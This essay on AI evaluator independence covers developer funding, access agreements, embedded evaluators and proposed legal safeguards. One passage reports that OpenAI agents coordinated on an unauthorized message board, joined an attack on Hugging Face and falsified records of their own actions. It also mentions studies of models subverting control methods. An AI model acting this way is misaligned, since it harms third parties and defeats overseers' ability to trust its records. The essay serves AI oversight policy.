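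Drug user fees give the industry the most say. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for regulating human drugs. Every five years the FDA negotiates with the industry over how to use the money, and Congress then renews the law authorizing the fees. Most of the FDA's promises concern speed, such as finishing 90% of standard reviews within ten months of accepting an application. Companies pay whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

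But the negotiations affect what the agency does. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, which mattered more to patients than to the companies paying the fees. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data, so this is weaker evidence than the spending restriction. The comparison with tobacco suggests that legislators should set the amount of any AI fee themselves and keep the payers out of negotiations over its use.

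### Developers' money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funding, and other technology companies also support it. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of alignment research, gave a good reason for the gift in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, saying the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

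The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its expert reviewers, rather than the developers, appear to choose the ordinary grants, but the funders can set some conditions. In its call for proposals, AISI said that companies applying for grants would face additional terms based on the funders' requirements. It also said that the partners might consider paying for projects above the usual £1 million limit, which could give them more say over the largest grants.

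The project's advisers have potential conflicts of interest too. Computer Weekly lists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter on its advisory board. Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. There is no evidence that either improperly influenced a decision, but AISI could remove most of the doubt by publishing who assessed each proposal and who recused themselves.

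The greater risk is that AISI may want another gift from OpenAI. Without OpenAI's money, the project would have had about £21.4 million and could have funded roughly 12 fewer grants of average size. An official planning a second round would know this when deciding whether to fund a study likely to embarrass OpenAI.

### Access by invitation

Even if developers could not influence the research through funding, they would still control access to their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment from developers for its assessments. It reports on its website that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, roughly twice the size of the Alignment Project, but it still needs developers to give it access.

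Government testers also depend on developers for access to models. The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that these memorandums of understanding provided access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. AISI also tests models by arrangement with their developers. These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked a published result could offer less access next time.

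METR's terms with developers have improved a good deal since its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. METR clarified that those tests should not be called audits, partly because it had done them under nondisclosure agreements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of the companies had the right to approve the report, but each could withdraw silently before agreeing to the release of its information. Each could also redact non-public information about itself.

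METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The lack of comparisons would be a serious loss for a regulator, which may have to decide whether one developer's model is safer than another's.

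OpenAI had more control over METR's next major investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study its agents' behavior. Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could redact any non-public information. Earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack were out of scope. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

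OpenAI had planned two days of site visits, but these grew to six as the investigators raised questions about the data. They received a more comprehensive set of transcripts only on their third visit. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and said this affected their judgment while drafting and editing.

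The published findings were still damaging. The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and that some had worked out how to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI probably had less influence over these findings than over which questions could be investigated. Nobody could investigate whether its planned fixes would work, for example. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and suggested that the law should force companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

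### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Negotiations over the details were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working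 at another at the same time, which would also make it harder for the same team to compare developers.

Anthropic then gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to many internal systems. It is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. The terms of the main arrangements in 2026 differ a good deal:

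| | What evaluators get | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Withdraw silently beforehand, or redact its own non-public information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days on site and over a thousand transcripts | Redact non-public information |
| Anthropic, first tier | A narrow investigation | Refuse to approve it |
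| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Redact, though evaluators can object publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier | Access like an employee's | Redact, though evaluators can object publicly |
| OpenAI's November pilots | Access limited to agreed topics | Redact confidential information |

The OpenAI pilots are useful but limited. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's pilot comes closest to the research a regulator needs because it examines the tests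 as well as the models. Goodfire's work is less of an outside check because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reproduces an NPR story, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem privately. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises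 the choice of groups but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge.

Evaluators who depend on an invitation can publish criticism and still be invited back. OpenAI chose METR again in November, less than three months after the damaging report on the Hugging Face attack. Invited evaluators may also see evidence that outsiders can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on evidence the public couldn't see. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and a company that expected a worse report might not invite anyone.

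### A set of safeguards

A compulsory levy could replace developers' gifts. The tobacco fee is the best model, because its total is fixed and the regulator doesn't lose money by restricting a product. If five developers together owed £27 million and one earned 40% of their combined revenue, that developer would pay £10.8 million. The law should define the payers broadly, to avoid repeating the e-cigarette mistake, and taxpayers could fund research on questions that today's developers may never face. A levy would take longer to arrange because it needs legislation, whereas OpenAI's gift arrived within seven months of the Alignment Project's launch. A fixed total would also be rigid, and inflation would slowly reduce its value.

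Developers should have no vote on which projects receive money. They could still propose questions and point out factual errors, as long as the funder published their comments. Reviewers would have to declare their shares, grants and recent employers. Without developers voting, the panel would sometimes fund a study that developers' staff already knew would fail, because the most relevant results may be unpublished.

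The law should guarantee access to models. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses access. Other countries could give similar powers to a regulator or national institute. After serious incidents, they could follow the US National Transportation Safety Board, which lets manufacturers help gather facts about a crash but excludes them from the analysis.

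Researchers outside official programs need protection as well. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, partly because the law doesn't protect independent evaluation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asks companies to promise legal and technical protection for good-faith research. Such a promise requires little of companies, but it would have to exclude people who use research as a cover for attacks.

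Wider access creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes no sensitive information leaked. Evaluators' information also needs protection, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to keep it private. A developer that can watch an embedded team design a test can train its next model to pass it. Double-blind facilities, where neither side sees the other's secrets, would protect both, but they would be expensive and would not suit interpretability research that needs a model's weights.

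Preregistration means filing a plan for a study, including how to judge success, before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from picking the most convenient measure afterwards. In a 2015 study, Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large heart trials funded by NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. Preregistration became standard around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin considered it a likely reason for the fall, although treatments and trial methods had also changed.

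For AI, the plan should name the model version, the scenarios and the number of runs. A fixed plan makes research less flexible. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, couldn't have planned to study a message board that nobody expected. Researchers should therefore be free to report unplanned findings, as long as they label them as unplanned and retest them on new cases before a regulator relies on them.

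Researchers should also have a right to publish after a limited security review. The developer might have 30 days to object, and could do so only on grounds listed in advance, such as an unrepaired vulnerability or instructions for making a weapon. A qualified official outside the company would settle disputes, and the published research would state how much the reviewer had removed and on what grounds. If the developer missed the deadline, publication would go ahead. These rules would sometimes expose information that a developer could have sold or that a rival could use. Reuters points out that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, so no list of grounds will prevent every dispute.

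Limits on changing jobs are the hardest safeguard to get right. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked for a developer in the past two years would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are trained. A narrower rule could bar former employees from judging their old company's models for two years and require them to sell their shares. A person who left one of five developers could then still evaluate the other four developers' models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic already expects its evaluators to own no shares in the company and take no funding from it.

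Moves from research organizations to developers are harder to limit than moves the other way. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a new job. A nonprofit there probably couldn't prevent its staff from joining a developer, though it could take them off that developer's assessment as soon as they started job talks. Public bodies can impose stricter waiting periods, but they would have to pay more to attract people who accept them.

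If legislators could adopt only two of these safeguards, they should choose guaranteed access and the right to publish, because without them a developer can prevent or suppress a study. Readers can't correct for a study they never see, but they can take a study's funding or a researcher's last job into account if the paper discloses them.

### Independence from governments

Governments have interests in these results too. The US Atomic Energy Commission played down awkward safety research while promoting nuclear power, and several governments now both promote AI and test it. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants more people to use AI. Computer Weekly reports that the department values alignment research partly because it would increase trust and support adoption. A finding that popular models can't be trusted would not serve the department's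 aim of getting more people to use AI.

A government may also own part of a developer. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral, the country's leading AI company. French officials who reported a serious flaw in a Mistral model would reduce the value of a public investment and might hurt the country's best chance of competing with American companies. Nothing suggests that they have hidden such a flaw, but a foreign regulator would have reason to want a second opinion.

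Political priorities can also affect which risks officials test. A change of administration altered the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Carvao argues that testing before release becomes risky without legal limits and protection from political interference, and wants Congress to define which models and risks the testing covers.

Legislators could protect a testing institute by giving its director a fixed term, allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, and setting its budget for several years. They could also require it to publish its agreements with developers and give its scientists the same right to publish as outside researchers. These protections would make the institute less accountable to voters if it performed badly, and they may also fail. The law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency,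 neglect of duty or misconduct, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

Repeating important trials abroad would provide a check that no single government controls. If the French institute cleared a Mistral model, the British or Japanese institute could repeat the test with its own scenarios. This would take more money and time, and allies might still be reluctant to embarrass one another. The agreement should therefore require all the institutes to publish their results on the same day, before any government has seen another's results.
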